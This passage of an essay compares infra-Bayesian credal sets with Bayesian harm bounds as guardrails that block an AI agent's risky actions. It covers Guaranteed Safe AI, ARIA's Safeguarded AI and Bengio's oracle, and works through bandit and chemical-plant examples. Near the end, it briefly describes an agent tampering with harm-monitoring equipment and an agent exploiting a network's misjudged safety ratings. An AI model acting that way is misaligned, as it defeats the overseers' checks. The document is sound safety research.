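Aryal and colleagues don't state the chance of a catastrophe per pull or the length of a run, but the figures fit a 1% chance and runs of 100 steps. Each pull of the trapped arm would then lose 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 points on average to catastrophes and gain 0.4 over the other arm, for a net loss of 9.6. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret in the risky setting would therefore equal the expected net loss from one pull of the trapped arm, and the misled Bayesian's would equal the loss from 63 or 64 pulls.

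The misled Bayesian keeps pulling because she starts with low odds of a risky world, and only a catastrophe would change them much. Each pull without one lowers them by about 1%. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls is $1-0.99^{100}\approx63\%$, close to the reported rate. Aryal and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its posterior weights and acts as if it were true. This lowered the misled Bayesian's median regret only to 595.2.

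The infra-Bayesian agent acts as if every world were risky. After a few pulls, it can tell which arm probably gives the higher reward, and it then avoids that arm. In a safe world, it typically pulls the worse arm 99 times out of 100 and loses 0.4 points each time. A longer run would not help, because the agent gets no evidence that an arm is safe by avoiding it. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge this loss in safe worlds. They also acknowledge that their agent's regret bounds are still linear, so total regret can keep growing in proportion to time.

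The medians make the last Bayesian in the table look slightly better than she is, because they leave out the 1% of worlds where she walks into the trap. Her regret of about 600 in those worlds adds roughly 6 points to her average. That is still far less than the infra-Bayesian agent's 39.6.

These results do not bear on non-realizability, although Aryal and colleagues motivate their work with it, because both kinds of world are in every agent's hypothesis class. The misled Bayesian's prior is bad, but it contains a grain of truth because it gives the truth a weight of 1%. The experiment therefore shows how much a bad prior can hurt performance within 100 steps, and that an agent without a prior on this one question avoids that harm.

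The problem also arose only because the Bayesian gave a quite low probability, $r$, to the world being risky. Once she knows which arm pays better, she expects $0.7-10r$ from it and 0.3 from the other, so she avoids the better-paying arm if $r$ is above 4%. A Bayesian who started at 10% or 50% would have behaved almost exactly like the infra-Bayesian agent. The infra-Bayesian approach helps if a designer can't be trusted to tell a 1% risk from a 10% one. But a designer who knew only that the risk was probably below 4% would do worse by using it.

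A test of non-realizability would leave the truth out of both agents' hypotheses. For example, the trap could be on the worse-paying arm, a possibility that none of the hypotheses includes. The infra-Bayesian agent guards only against the worst case in its set, which is a trap on the better-paying arm, so it settles on the arm that has the trap. Its chance of a catastrophe within 100 steps is again about 63%. The Bayesian agent that expects 1% of worlds to be risky chooses the better-paying arm and is nearly always safe.

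### Too narrow or too wide

The guarantee that Kosoy described on AXRP requires the set to contain the environment. A wider set is more likely to do so, but it can also rule out more actions.

Suppose an action gains 1 point but risks a harm that loses 3,000 points, while declining it scores 0. The designer gives the agent a single law that caps the probability of the harm.

| Upper limit in the law | Worst-case expected loss from harm | Choice | Average result if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 | Average result if the true rate is 1 in 100,000 |
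|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | act | −0.5 | +0.97 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | decline | 0 | 0 |
| No limit | 3,000 | decline | 0 | 0 |

With the narrowest set, the agent believes it is guaranteed to gain 0.7 points per action. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, it loses half a point per action, because the set excludes the true rate. With the other two sets, it passes up almost a full point per action if the harm is very rare. The agent with no limit also declines every other action that could conceivably lead to the harm, unless the benefit exceeds 3,000 points.

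A wide set makes an agent cautious only if it leaves some option that the agent can rely on. So far, we have assumed that declining is safe. But if the law permits anything, Murphy can cause the harm even if the agent declines. The worst case is then −2,999 for acting and −3,000 for declining, so the agent acts. Similarly, if both arms in the interval bandit could have any reward probability from 0 to 1, neither would guarantee any reward, and the agent would have no reason to prefer arm 2.

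Choosing a set requires fewer arbitrary decisions than choosing a prior. Suppose a designer knows only that the rate of harm is between one in a million and one in 1,000. If she spreads her probability evenly over the rates, the average rate is about 1 in 2,000. If she spreads it evenly over their logarithms, so that each factor of ten gets equal weight, the average is about 1 in 6,900. Both are reasonable ways to express ignorance, but the action above has an expected loss of 1.5 points under the first prior and only about 0.43 under the second, so an agent would decline with the first and act with the second. If the designer uses the whole interval as the set, she doesn't have to choose between the scales. The worst-case expected loss is 3 points, at a rate of one in 1,000, so the agent declines.

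The disadvantage is that the decision depends entirely on one end of the interval. Lowering the upper limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 reverses the choice, while changing the lower limit makes no difference. The ends of a range are usually what people know least about. In the interval bandit, the agent prefers arm 2 because its lower limit is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for arm 1. If arm 2's lower limit were revised to 0.29, the agent would switch to arm 1, even though arm 2 could still yield as much as 0.8. The same revision would barely affect a Bayesian with a uniform prior.

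Data can correct a prior that gives the truth too little weight, as eventually happens with the misled Bayesian after her first catastrophe. But the error is permanent if a single set leaves out the truth, just as a Bayesian hypothesis with zero weight stays at zero.

An agent can reduce this risk by holding several laws, some narrower than others, and falling back on a wider law if the data contradict a narrow one. But it then needs weights for the laws, and these matter a great deal before it has any data. Suppose an agent has one law with an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 and another with no limit, and that declining is again safe. In the weighted average, the action loses more than it gains unless the second law's weight is below about 1 in 4,300. The designer, who started with sets to avoid making up a probability, therefore still has to choose a very precise one.

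Kosoy hopes that general principles can supply most of the hypotheses, so that designers don't have to pick them one by one. In her exchange with Matolcsi, she pointed to Solomonoff's prior with limits on computing resources, which she says "almost" works. It is intractable, but only if P and NP are different, that is, if some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. She thinks this obstacle might easily disappear for some variation of the prior. Another option is what she calls Turing reinforcement learning, in which the agent represents hypotheses symbolically, as people seem to do, and so can consider far more of them. If either idea worked for laws, a designer would only have to choose a general preference for simple laws, but a simple law can still be too narrow or too wide for a particular decision.

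### Inferring the set from data

Another option is to estimate the set from data, which Michele Caprio and colleagues proposed in 2024 as credal learning theory. Classical statistical learning theory bounds a model's errors when the training data and the data it is later used on come from the same distribution, but in practice the distribution often changes. Caprio and colleagues therefore infer a credal set from several training sets, which may come from different distributions. They then prove error bounds that hold for every distribution in the credal set, including those that match none of the training sets exactly.

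In a simple version, engineers might measure a machine's failure rate in nine factories and find values from 0.1% to 0.5%. The credal set contains every rate in that range, so anyone who installs the machine in a tenth factory plans for 0.5%.

This replaces a designer's guess with measurements, but the set may still not contain the truth. If the tenth factory is no different in kind from the others, it has a 1 in 10 chance of having the highest failure rate of all ten. With data from 99 factories, the chance that the next one exceeds them all falls to 1 in 100. These numbers no longer apply if the new factory differs in some important way, such as being the first in a humid climate.

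The measurements are uncertain too. A machine with a true failure rate of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of working 1,000 times in a row. If a factory reports no failures in 1,000 uses, the engineers should extend its range of failure rates to at least 0.3%, and further if they want to be more than 95% confident. For very rare failures, this margin can be much larger than the true rate, so it largely determines the worst case. The engineers still have to choose a confidence level and decide which factories are similar enough to count.

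Data help least when the environment adapts to the agent. Suppose Bob, before he meets Omega, records several long series of bets against people who choose their questions at random. He wins about half the bets in every series. A credal set inferred from these records contains only win rates close to one half, so Bob accepts Omega's bets and loses three times out of four. Ingrid's set allows for an opponent like Omega because she knew who would choose the questions, not because of any records of past bets.

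## What follows for world models used to bound harm

Bob and Ingrid risk only their own money when they decide what Omega might do. Some AI safety researchers want to base a more serious decision on the same kind of belief. In their design, an AI agent proposes an action, and a separate world model estimates the probability that the action will cause a specified harm. The action goes ahead only if that probability is below a limit people set in advance.

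If the world model holds a credal set $C$, the natural test for an action $a$ and a harm $H$ is

$$\max_{P\in C}P(H\mid a)\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the limit. A Bayesian mixture would compare its single forecast of harm with $\varepsilon$ instead. With a limit of 1%, a credal set that puts the harm anywhere between 0.1% and 3% blocks the action. A mixture that averages over the same range and arrives at 0.8% allows it.

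*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the general form of this design, which has three parts: a world model, a safety specification that defines which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks the agent's behaviour against both. The paper argues that testing alone cannot do this job. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without an intervention, its failure rate under those conditions is probably below one in a million miles. But if human drivers later become more aggressive around such cars, that figure no longer applies.

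In their abstract, they ask for a world model that handles both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. Their formal definition is looser and allows a single model, a set of models or a distribution over models. It also requires the world model to cover every future effect that bears on safety and, where feasible, to over-approximate those effects. A model over-approximates a system if it permits everything the system can do, and possibly more. If a truck always stops in 35 to 45 metres, a model that permits 30 to 60 metres over-approximates it, but one that permits only 38 to 42 does not. An over-approximating world model is therefore a true law in the infra-Bayesian sense.

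The verifier's guarantee holds only relative to the world model. A flawless proof about a false model gives no protection.

### Dalrymple's infra-Bayesian world model

David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, had already proposed an infra-Bayesian version of this design. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a post by Kolly and Segerie that he proofread, explains the proposal. AI systems close to human level would translate scientific knowledge into one formal model of the world, and people would check the model line by line. Developers would then train a policy inside the model and deploy it only if they had a proof that its probability of satisfying agreed constraints falls within a stated range.

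For each state, the model would return an infra-Bayesian distribution over the next states instead of an ordinary one. Where scientists have competing theories, the model could keep them all without a probability for each, and the proof would cover the worst case. Kolly and Segerie compare this to modelling prices on a financial market. An analyst may know that a crash is possible without having grounds to assign it a probability, and a credal set can still include it. They acknowledge that the approach does not address unknown unknowns, the possibilities nobody has thought of.

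They write that the set of models must be large enough that reality is "not too distant" from it. The theorems require more than this, because they assume the truth lies inside the set. A set that doesn't contain the truth is still useful if someone can bound how far away the truth is. Suppose the set limits the probability of harm from a 100-step plan to 0.1%, and the true probabilities at each step differ from those of some model in the set by at most 0.01 percentage points for any event. Over the whole plan, the errors can total 1 percentage point, which is ten times the original bound, so the bound on harm rises to 1.1%.

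Kolly and Segerie knew of no infra-Bayesian simulation of any size, and they reported Kosoy's estimate that only three people fully understood the theory. Aryal and colleagues have since built working agents, but only for small problems such as two-armed bandits.

A different objection, raised by a commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, is that being conservative about an infra-Bayesian world model doesn't help much, because most of the difficulty lies in predicting the world at all. The commenter borrowed someone else's example of software with undiscovered security holes. To let an AI system release code, the world model would have to distinguish code with such holes from safe code. If the credal set allows for a hole in every program, every program is blocked, and narrowing the set takes the same detailed knowledge that a Bayesian would need. I find this objection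 convincing within its limited scope, since a credal set can represent what nobody knows but can't supply the missing knowledge.

### What the Safeguarded AI programme kept

Dalrymple took a narrower version of his plan to ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research + Invention Agency, where he directed a programme called Safeguarded AI. Its first aim was to show that the approach works in at least one limited domain, such as balancing an electricity grid. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, calls the system that checks the agent a "gatekeeper".

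Imprecise probability is central to the thesis. Dalrymple wanted one framework for both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. He wanted it to be a monad, a construction from category theory that gives a uniform rule for chaining uncertain steps. For example, a valve might jam with a probability between 1% and 2%, and a jammed valve might make a tank overflow with a probability between 10% and 50%. Chaining the two steps gives a probability between 0.1% and 1% that the valve jams and makes the tank overflow.

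Dalrymple goes beyond ordinary probability because not every space of possibilities comes with a natural probability measure. In an appendix, he notes that Mio, Sarkis and Vignudelli, who study probability and nondeterminism in programs, had independently found nearly the same structure as Kosoy and Appel. Both groups use closed convex sets of distributions whose total probability may be less than one. In the theory of programs, the missing probability can represent the chance that a program never finishes. Dalrymple asked researchers to unify the two versions.

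But he did not commit the programme to the maxmin rule. He also pointed to a rule by Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung that gives each distribution in a set a weight and minimises the largest weighted regret. A designer can therefore use credal sets to describe the world without making every decision as Ingrid does.

The thesis also avoids one problem with worst-case reasoning. If a storm might black out a city whatever the AI system does, a plain limit on the probability of a blackout could forbid every action, including doing nothing. Dalrymple therefore gives the example of a specification that counts only harm to people who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing and the unknowns had turned out the same way. Blackouts that the storm would cause anyway then don't count. Suppose the storm causes a blackout with a probability of up to 5%, and a proposed switching operation adds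 at most 0.3% through its own faults. A limit of 1% would allow the operation. However, the specification ignores harm the system could have prevented but didn't.

In May 2026, Nora Ammann, the new programme director, published version 2.0 of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, which substantially changes the plan. AI had progressed faster than expected, and an early international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme cancelled its machine-learning area, moved the £18 million set aside for it into mathematical tools, and dropped the goal of building that consensus. It now aims to help AI agents write formally verified software and models, starting with cybersecurity.

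The programme still aims for a framework that covers both kinds of uncertainty, and still includes specifications that compare harm with doing nothing. But Ammann no longer proposes a particular mathematical form for that framework, and her reading list omits Kosoy and Appel. She describes progress as a move from deterministic to probabilistic to imprecise probabilistic models, so credal sets come last. Knightian uncertainty also matters less for the programme's first applications, since source code largely determines what a program does.

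In August 2026, ARIA's project list for *Safeguarded AI* showed Kosoy's project, "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", as closed. Six of the other 21 theory projects were also listed as closed, so the closure need not reflect a judgement on infra-Bayesianism. The theory teams' stated goal is still to over-approximate real systems soundly, and ARIA lists imprecise probability among their areas of expertise.

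### A Bayesian bound on harm

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has pursued a Bayesian version of the same idea. He had outlined it by December 2023 in a talk, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues then proved bounds of this kind in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). The oracle is an idealised system that can compute exact posterior weights for a countable set of theories about the world, each of which gives a probability of harm for every proposed action.

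They introduce the problem with a committee of experts, one of whom has the right theory, though nobody knows which. If the committee averages its estimates of harm, the majority can outvote the expert who is right. If it always adopts the highest estimate, the result is never below the true probability. But one eccentric member could then block everything, so the committee should also consider how plausible each theory is given the data.

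Their first result covers data that are i.i.d., meaning that the observations are independent and all come from the same distribution. For data $D$ and a proposed action in its context $x$, the system searches for the theory

$$\tilde\tau=\arg\max_{\tau}\ P(\tau\mid D)\,P(H\mid x,\tau,D),$$

which is cautious but plausible because it scores well on the product of posterior weight and probability of harm. If the true theory has a positive prior weight and all the theories differ from one another, then with probability one there comes a time after which the harm probability under $\tilde\tau$ is never below the true one.

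With enough data, the true theory $\tau^*$ has a higher posterior weight than any other. The search picks the theory $\tilde\tau$ with the largest product of posterior weight and probability of harm, so this product is at least as large for $\tilde\tau$ as for $\tau^*$. Since the weight of $\tilde\tau$ is no larger than that of $\tau^*$, its probability of harm must be at least as high.

Suppose three theories have posterior weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the probability of harm under them is 0.1%, 2% and 5%. The products of weight and harm probability are 0.0006, 0.006 and 0.005, so the search picks the second theory and the bound is 2%. The weighted average is about 1.2%. If the third theory is true, both figures are too low. The guarantee begins only when the true theory has the largest posterior weight, and a designer can't tell from the theorem when that will happen or whether it already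 has.

An agent's data are not i.i.d., because its actions affect what it sees. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use the fact that the true theory is unlikely to lose much weight. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the probability is at least $1-\delta$ that its posterior weight never falls below $\delta$ times its prior weight. They compare one divided by the true theory's weight to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. Such a stock has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever rising to 20 times its starting price, because otherwise buying it and waiting to sell at that price would be profitable. With a prior weight of 1/1000 and $\delta$ = 5%, the true theory's weight therefore has at least a 95% chance of never dropping below 1/20,000.

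The simplest bound that follows from this is

$$P(H\mid x,\tau^*,D)\ \le\ \sup_{\tau}\frac{P(\tau\mid D)\,P(H\mid x,\tau,D)}{\delta\,P(\tau^*)}.$$

The bound is valid but often useless. With the same prior weight and $\delta$, if the leading theory has a weight of 0.9 and assigns the harm a probability of one in a million, the bound is at least 1.8%. If that theory assigns the harm a probability of one in 10,000, the bound exceeds 100%.

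A better bound comes from ranking the theories by posterior weight and keeping each one that has at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory kept. If $\alpha<\delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the bound holds at all times and for all proposed actions.

So the Bayesian design also ends in a worst case over a set, though here the prior and the data determine the set's members. To set $\alpha$ correctly, a designer needs to know how much prior weight the true theory has, not just that it has some. With a prior weight of 1/1000, $\alpha$ must be below 1/20,000 for a 95% guarantee. Under a simplicity prior, a true theory that takes 100 bits to describe might have a weight of $2^{-100}$, and $\alpha$ would have to be below about $4\times10^{-32}$. The set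 would then include nearly every theory the data had not practically ruled out, and at least one of them would probably predict harm.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these bounds on a bandit with ten arms. Each arm has ten binary features, and a hidden list of ten 0s and 1s determines which features count towards the reward. The agent knows the features but has to infer the list. Each reward also includes a little random noise. If a reward exceeds the highest average reward of any arm, the bandit explodes and kills the agent. Pulling the best arm therefore sets off an explosion half the time, so an agent that seeks reward tends to choose dangerous arms.

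Each episode has up to 25 pulls. Before each pull, a guardrail blocks every arm whose estimated probability of an explosion is above a threshold. The estimate can be the ordinary Bayesian average, either of the two cautious bounds (the i.i.d. search or the worst case over plausible theories), or the true probability, which serves as a benchmark. The experiment ran 10,000 episodes with each estimate.

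With a low threshold, the average prevented all deaths, as the benchmark did. With higher thresholds, agents under the average died slightly more often than under the benchmark and earned somewhat less. Results for the worst case over plausible theories depended heavily on $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the worst case blocked almost nothing and many agents died early. With $\alpha$ close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so agents rarely died but earned little. In between, it did about as well as the average. This bandit's data do not satisfy the conditions for the i.i.d. search, which was about as cautious as the worst case with a low $\alpha$.

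The 1,024 possible lists are equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below about 0.00005, which is at the cautious end of the range. A designer who raises $\alpha$ to get a useful agent can lose the theorem's protection. With large values of $\alpha$, the bound usually underestimated the danger of the most dangerous arm.

Even a perfect estimate doesn't make a loose threshold safe. If the threshold were 10% per pull, an agent that took a 10% risk every time would have a 93% chance of dying within 25 pulls. To keep the total risk over those 25 pulls below 1%, the threshold would have to be about 0.04% per pull.

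The hidden list is always one of the agent's hypotheses, so the experiment measures how much caution reduces the agent's performance, but not what happens when the hypotheses leave out the hidden list.

### When no theory includes the danger

In the introduction to the 2025 revision of the oracle paper, Bengio and colleagues state more explicitly that the bounds depend on the true theory having nonzero prior weight. They add that if the class excludes the true theory and the data are i.i.d., the posterior concentrates on the nearest theories, as in the earlier results on misspecified classes. Those theories can still be badly wrong about harm, because errors about rare events barely affect log loss.

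The same limit applies to Scientist AI, which Bengio and others proposed in 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The system would have no goals of its own. It would generate theories to explain data and answer questions by weighing those theories, with explicit uncertainty. One proposed use is as a guardrail for AI agents. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop Scientist AI. Weighing many theories protects against overconfidence in any one, but a theory the system never generates can't raise its estimate of harm. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a set of forum notes on the harm bound, lists robustness to misspecification among the pieces still missing, along with uncountable classes of theories and a formal definition of harm. The notes treat these as hard but well-defined problems.

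An invented example shows how much the missing theory can matter. An AI system runs a chemical plant and proposes 100 kinds of action that nobody has tried. Its world model has two equally plausible theories, one that puts the probability of harm at 0.1% for each action and one that puts it at 1%. In reality, 95 of the actions have a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and the other five have a 20% chance because of a chemical reaction that neither theory includes. The limit on the probability of harm is 2% per action, and declining an action is safe.

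| Belief about untested actions | Harm bound | Actions allowed | Expected harms if each allowed action runs once | Safer actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two theories, 0.1% and 1% | 1% | 100 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Credal set, 0 to 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| Credal set, 0 to 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| Credal set, 0 to 1.5% | 1.5% | 100 | 1.1 | 0 |

The cautious Bayesian adopts the more pessimistic theory and still allows all five dangerous actions. More data won't raise the bound above 1%. If the plant repeats one of these actions 100 times and causes harm 20 times, the odds in favour of the 1% theory rise to about $5\times10^{19}$ to 1, because it predicted the harms better than its rival.

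A human supervisor would have noticed much sooner that something was wrong. If the probability of harm were at most 1%, two or more harms would occur in the first ten attempts in fewer than one in 200 runs. Both versions of the Safeguarded AI thesis include this kind of monitoring, to check whether incoming data still fit the world model. But this monitoring raises an alarm only after something unexpected has happened, which is too late if the harm is a trap.

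The credal set that goes up to 30% contains the truth and prevents the harm, but it also blocks 95 actions that are well within the limit. The set that stops at 10% excludes the truth but leads to the same decisions. Any set with an upper bound above 2% simply bans untested actions, which a designer could do without a theory of imprecise probability. The narrowest set fails in the same way as the two theories.

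A Bayesian could also add a third theory that agrees with the other two except about untested actions, where it puts the probability of harm at 30%. Ordinary data would never count against this theory, because it predicts them as well as the other two do. Under the search for the highest product, it determines the bound only if its weight is above about 1.6%. Under the worst case over plausible theories, a weight of 1% is enough if $\alpha$ is 1% or less. A Bayesian who thinks of adding such a theory gets the same protection as the credal set provides, with the same drawbacks.

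To allow some actions, either design needs evidence that distinguishes the safe actions from the dangerous ones. If an action causes no harm in 149 tests, the engineers can be 95% confident that its rate of harm is below 2%. But one of the dangerous actions would cause its first harm after five tests on average, so the tests would have to take place in a simulation or a small-scale copy of the plant. The argument for safety would then depend on the simulation or copy including the unknown reaction.

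### Between a mixture and a fixed set

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), which Michael Cohen wrote with Marcus Hutter before he co-wrote the oracle paper, describes an agent that maximises its expected reward under the worst of its most probable world models. The agent applies the maxmin rule to a set of models that the posterior selects, and a setting controls how many models the set includes. The agent can also hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human operator, instead of choosing between a risky action and none at all.

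In the chemical plant, an operator who recognised the five dangerous actions could approve the other 95. The agent would learn from watching which actions the operator takes and would need to ask less often over time. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a mentor similarly to limit excessive caution in their own design. However, this works only if the operator knows something that isn't in the models. The 2020 paper's guarantees assume that the true world is among the agent's models, so the "unknown unknowns" in its title are events that the designers haven't foreseen but that some model in the class covers.

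Keeping several plausible theories also helps when the record of past harm might be unreliable. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts actual harm with one that predicts what the monitoring equipment will record as harm. As long as the equipment works, both predict the same data, so evidence can't separate them. If the equipment fails, the second theory gains weight because it predicts the faulty record better. Until the first failure, the worst-case set will probably contain both theories if $\alpha$ is small enough. If the first theory also counts tampering with the equipment as harm, the bound can stop the agent before it tampers for the first time.

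Burgess and Cohen, in *Partial Bayesian Models for Guaranteed Safe AI*, relax the assumption that one theory must be right about everything. An ordinary Bayesian theory has to give a probability for every observation, so a theory of the weather must also predict politics. A partial model can make no prediction for some observations, so a weather model can be active only when the next observation concerns the weather. The world model combines many of these partial models. Burgess has proved that if the class contains one accurate partial model, the combined forecasts become accurate at the times when that model is active. A harm bound like the oracle's also holds at those times, with probability $1-\delta$.

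Partial models, like laws, describe part of the world and leave the rest open. An accurate model of a plant's pumps stays useful even if every model of the plant's chemistry is wrong. Partial models also make the world model easier to check, because engineers can verify the pump model separately and reuse it in another plant.

The difference appears where no accurate model is active. An infra-Bayesian would then consider every outcome the law permits, while the combination of partial models may still give a single, confident figure. In the invented example, both theories could be active for the dangerous actions, where both would be wrong, and the bound would again be 1%. The system's weights also don't identify which model is accurate, so they can't show when the guarantee applies. Someone has to show that separately, for instance by establishing that the pump model holds at all pressures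 below a certain level.

### What a safety argument must defend

Developers who want permission to use one of these systems would have to convince a regulator or customer that the bound on harm is valid. What they need to show depends on the system's design.

| Design | What must be true of the world model | What makes the bound useless |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a cautious theory, with i.i.d. data | The true theory has positive prior weight and already leads the others | The true theory takes the lead too late |
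| Worst case over plausible theories | The true theory's prior weight is more than α/δ | A very small α lets in theories that predict harm everywhere |
| Partial models | An accurate model with enough prior weight is active for the proposed action | Few actions fall within any accurate model's scope |
| Credal set | The true probabilities for the proposed action lie inside the set | The set is so wide that it blocks nearly everything |

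For the first two designs, the developers must defend a complete theory of everything that produces the system's data. Such a theory is plausible for a bandit with 1,024 possible lists. For a system that acts in the open world, such a theory is false according to the argument from irreflexivity, and no amount of testing could establish it.

The claim for a credal set is easier to defend piece by piece. An engineer can show that a valve jams at most once in 10,000 uses without having a theory of the whole plant, and the chaining rule can combine many such limits. An outsider can also dispute one of these limits much more easily than a low prior weight on some complicated theory, because few people could say what the right weight would be. However, every limit in the chain has to hold under the conditions the agent will create. The valve's record comes from normal use, and an agent that opens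 and shuts it a thousand times an hour could push the jam rate above the limit.

The developers must also show that the system computes the bound correctly. Dalrymple preferred proofs that a small, trusted program can check, so that nobody has to trust the AI that found them, although he also allowed methods whose estimates become correct only in the limit. Bengio and colleagues expect to approximate posterior weights with neural networks, and list the resulting errors as an open problem. An agent that learns which actions the network wrongly rates as safe could exploit those errors even if the true theory has plenty of posterior weight.

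The safety argument is easiest where people have built the system themselves and know its rules. Ammann cites the seL4 microkernel, a small operating-system core that researchers have formally proved correct. In a US defence research programme, it withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. Such a proof needs no prior over theories of the world, though it does assume that the hardware behaves as modelled, a limited claim that engineers can test. The effort of proving things about a system has so far risen steeply with its size, and a power grid or an economy also contains people whose behaviour no specification fixes.
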